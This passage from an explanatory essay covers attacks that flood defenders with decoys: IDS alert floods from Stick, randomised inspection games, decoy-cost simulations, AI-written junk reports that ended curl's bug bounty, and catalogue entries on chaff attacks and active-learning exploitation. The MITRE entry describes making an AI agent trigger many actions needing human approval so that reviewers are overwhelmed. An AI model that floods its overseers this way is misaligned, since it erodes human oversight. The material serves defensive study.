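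Stick built packets that matched the signatures of Snort, the open-source detection system that Snot also targeted. Many detection systems judged each packet separately, so the attacker didn't need to open a real connection and could forge the sender's address. Giovanni, who wrote Stick, reported more than 450 alarms within two seconds. Posting as Cortez (2001), Giovanni also said that RealSecure 5.5, a commercial detection system, had shut itself off during testing.

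These floods were deliberate tests. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) list Stick and three similar tools (Snot, PCP and IDSwakeup) as ways to generate synthetic attack traffic. None of these accounts describes an intruder using such a tool to hide a real attack.

The comparison with active learning is also limited because a system with fixed signatures doesn't learn from the staff's verdicts. Giovanni did discuss systems that rank alarms by how unusual they are. Giovanni argued, but did not test, that if an attacker keeps sending fake anomalies, such a system starts to treat them as normal and gives a similar real attack a lower priority. This would be closer to an attack on a learner, because the flood would lower the real attack's rank as well as take up the staff's time.

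The simplest defence is to check that an alarm is genuine before showing it to anyone. For example, the system can ignore a suspicious packet unless it belongs to a real connection. The attacker then has to open connections to raise false alarms, which takes more work and makes the sender's address harder to forge.

Snort users also discussed alert thresholds. One of them, Steve, used a script that raised an alert only after several alarms from the same address. The threshold would filter out a flood from thousands of forged addresses, but it would also filter out an intruder who needed only one packet.

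### Why an inspector should choose alerts at random

Suppose an inspector has time to check only one of two types of alert. An undetected attack of type A causes a loss of 9, and one of type B causes a loss of 3. If the inspector always checks A, an attacker who knows this uses B and causes a loss of 3. If the inspector checks A with 75% probability and B otherwise, the expected loss is 2.25 for either attack. Randomising helps because neither attack always escapes inspection.

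Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, developed this idea into a game over many periods. Each period goes as follows:

1. Ordinary activity raises false alerts.
2. The attacker sees all the alerts and chooses attacks within a limited attack budget.
3. The attacks raise more alerts, which mix with the false ones.
4. The inspector sees how many alerts of each type are waiting and checks as many as the inspection budget allows.

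The attacker knows the inspector's probabilities but not the choices the inspector will make that period. The inspector detects an attack by checking any one of its alerts. If *n* alerts of one type are waiting, *s* of them come from an attack, and the inspector checks *k* at random, the attack escapes with probability

C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If the attack raises several types of alert, the inspector multiplies these probabilities together.

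There are too many possible policies to compare them all, so Tong and colleagues start with a few for each side and calculate the best random mixture of them. They then train a neural network to find a better response for each side, add these responses to the list and repeat. In their experiments, this took fewer than 15 repetitions.

They tested the method on recorded network traffic using Suricata, an intrusion-detection system. The recordings came from only ten ordinary desktop computers, so they multiplied the false alerts by 100, to about 91,800 every half hour. In the main comparison, the inspector could check 1,000 of them. The method did about 50% better than dividing inspections evenly among alert types. Following Suricata's fixed priorities did worse than either, because the attacker could choose attacks whose alerts the inspector rarely checked.

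On a set of 284,807 card transactions, the method's losses were typically at least 25% lower than those of the alternatives. One alternative did 8% to 13% better against a simple attacker who always chose the attacks with the highest immediate value, but worse against one who adapted to it.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models attackers who weigh the gain from misusing a database against the chance that an auditor will catch them. If that chance is high enough, they may not attack.

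### What decoys do to random inspection

In Tong and colleagues' model, false alerts come from ordinary users, and the attacker can raise alerts only by carrying out attacks that the inspector might detect. Their results therefore don't show how well random inspection works against a deliberate flood of false alerts.

In their data, one attack on a website raises six alerts of a type that ordinary traffic raises about 1,600 times per half hour. By the formula, an inspector who checks 200 alerts of that type at random has about a 55% chance of detecting the attack. If the attacker adds 8,400 fake alerts of the same type, the chance falls to about 11%. At the rate Giovanni reported, Stick could produce that many in less than 40 seconds. To restore the original chance, the inspector would need to check about 1,250 alerts of this type, which is more than the budget for all types together.

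Dilution therefore makes random inspection less effective, as it does random querying. However, an inspector who misses all six alerts misses the attack, whereas a learner may still use other labels to classify a target correctly without querying it.

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) studies attackers who send decoys. In one example, an intruder repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login alerts keep the operators too busy to respond to the temperature alert.

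*RADAMS* (2021) simulates an operator whose inspection of one alert can be interrupted by new ones. The defence makes up to three of the next alerts less noticeable so that the operator can finish. It learns from experience how many to play down for each category, but an alert it plays down may be the real attack.

This defence reduced the expected loss by as much as 20%. But it no longer helped when a decoy cost a tenth as much as a real attack and more than 80% of the attacks were decoys. At the simulation's prices, an attacker can buy 67,500 decoys in 24 hours for $270, or one every 1.3 seconds, while inspecting a decoy that looks serious takes eight seconds on average. When decoys cost half as much as real attacks, the attacker did best with about equal numbers of decoys and real attacks.

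These results come from assumed costs and a simulated operator, but they suggest that making decoys more expensive may matter more than managing the queue better.

### Bug reports that overwhelmed a software project

Reviewers can also run out of time when nobody is trying to hide anything. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid rewards for reports of security flaws. In January 2026 its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the rewards after a flood of worthless reports written with AI. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, the project had received 7 submissions within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year.

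Twenty reports is far fewer than the thousands of alarms from Stick, but a maintainer may need hours to establish that a plausible report is wrong. A budget measured in working time can therefore run out after very few reports.

Stenberg had tried other defences first. LWN, a news site covering free software, reports that he added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banning them had little effect because they could create a new account the next day. Public shaming reduced the number of reports but didn't stop them.

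Stenberg also said that every report is labelled critical, so a project that reserves time for critical reports can't rely on the sender's label to identify them.

The people sending these reports apparently wanted money. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blames rewards for encouraging people to invent problems in bad faith. It doesn't suggest that anyone sent false reports to delay the discovery of a real flaw. Ending payments removes the motive for someone who wants a reward, but not for an attacker who benefits from the delay.

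### What security catalogues recommend

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. One entry, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, describes attackers who send a system worthless data so that it detects more supposed threats, and analysts then waste time reviewing and correcting its mistakes. If the system retrains on those corrections, the attack is very close to budget exhaustion.

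The entry also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. An attacker could make an agent generate many minor events or actions that need human approval. The entry cites no incident of either kind.

Another catalogue, AATMF, covers active learning directly. AATMF's *Active Learning Exploitation* notes that an attacker can control what a model learns by influencing which examples it selects, without changing any labels. Its highest-rated defence is to reserve part of the labelling budget for "safety-critical regions", the kinds of input on which mistakes would be especially dangerous. It also recommends combining several query rules and tracking how the budget is divided among categories of data.

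This is practitioners' advice, and the entry gives no test results. Tracking the budget could reveal a flood before the labels run out, if the injected inputs fall into a category that normally uses few labels.
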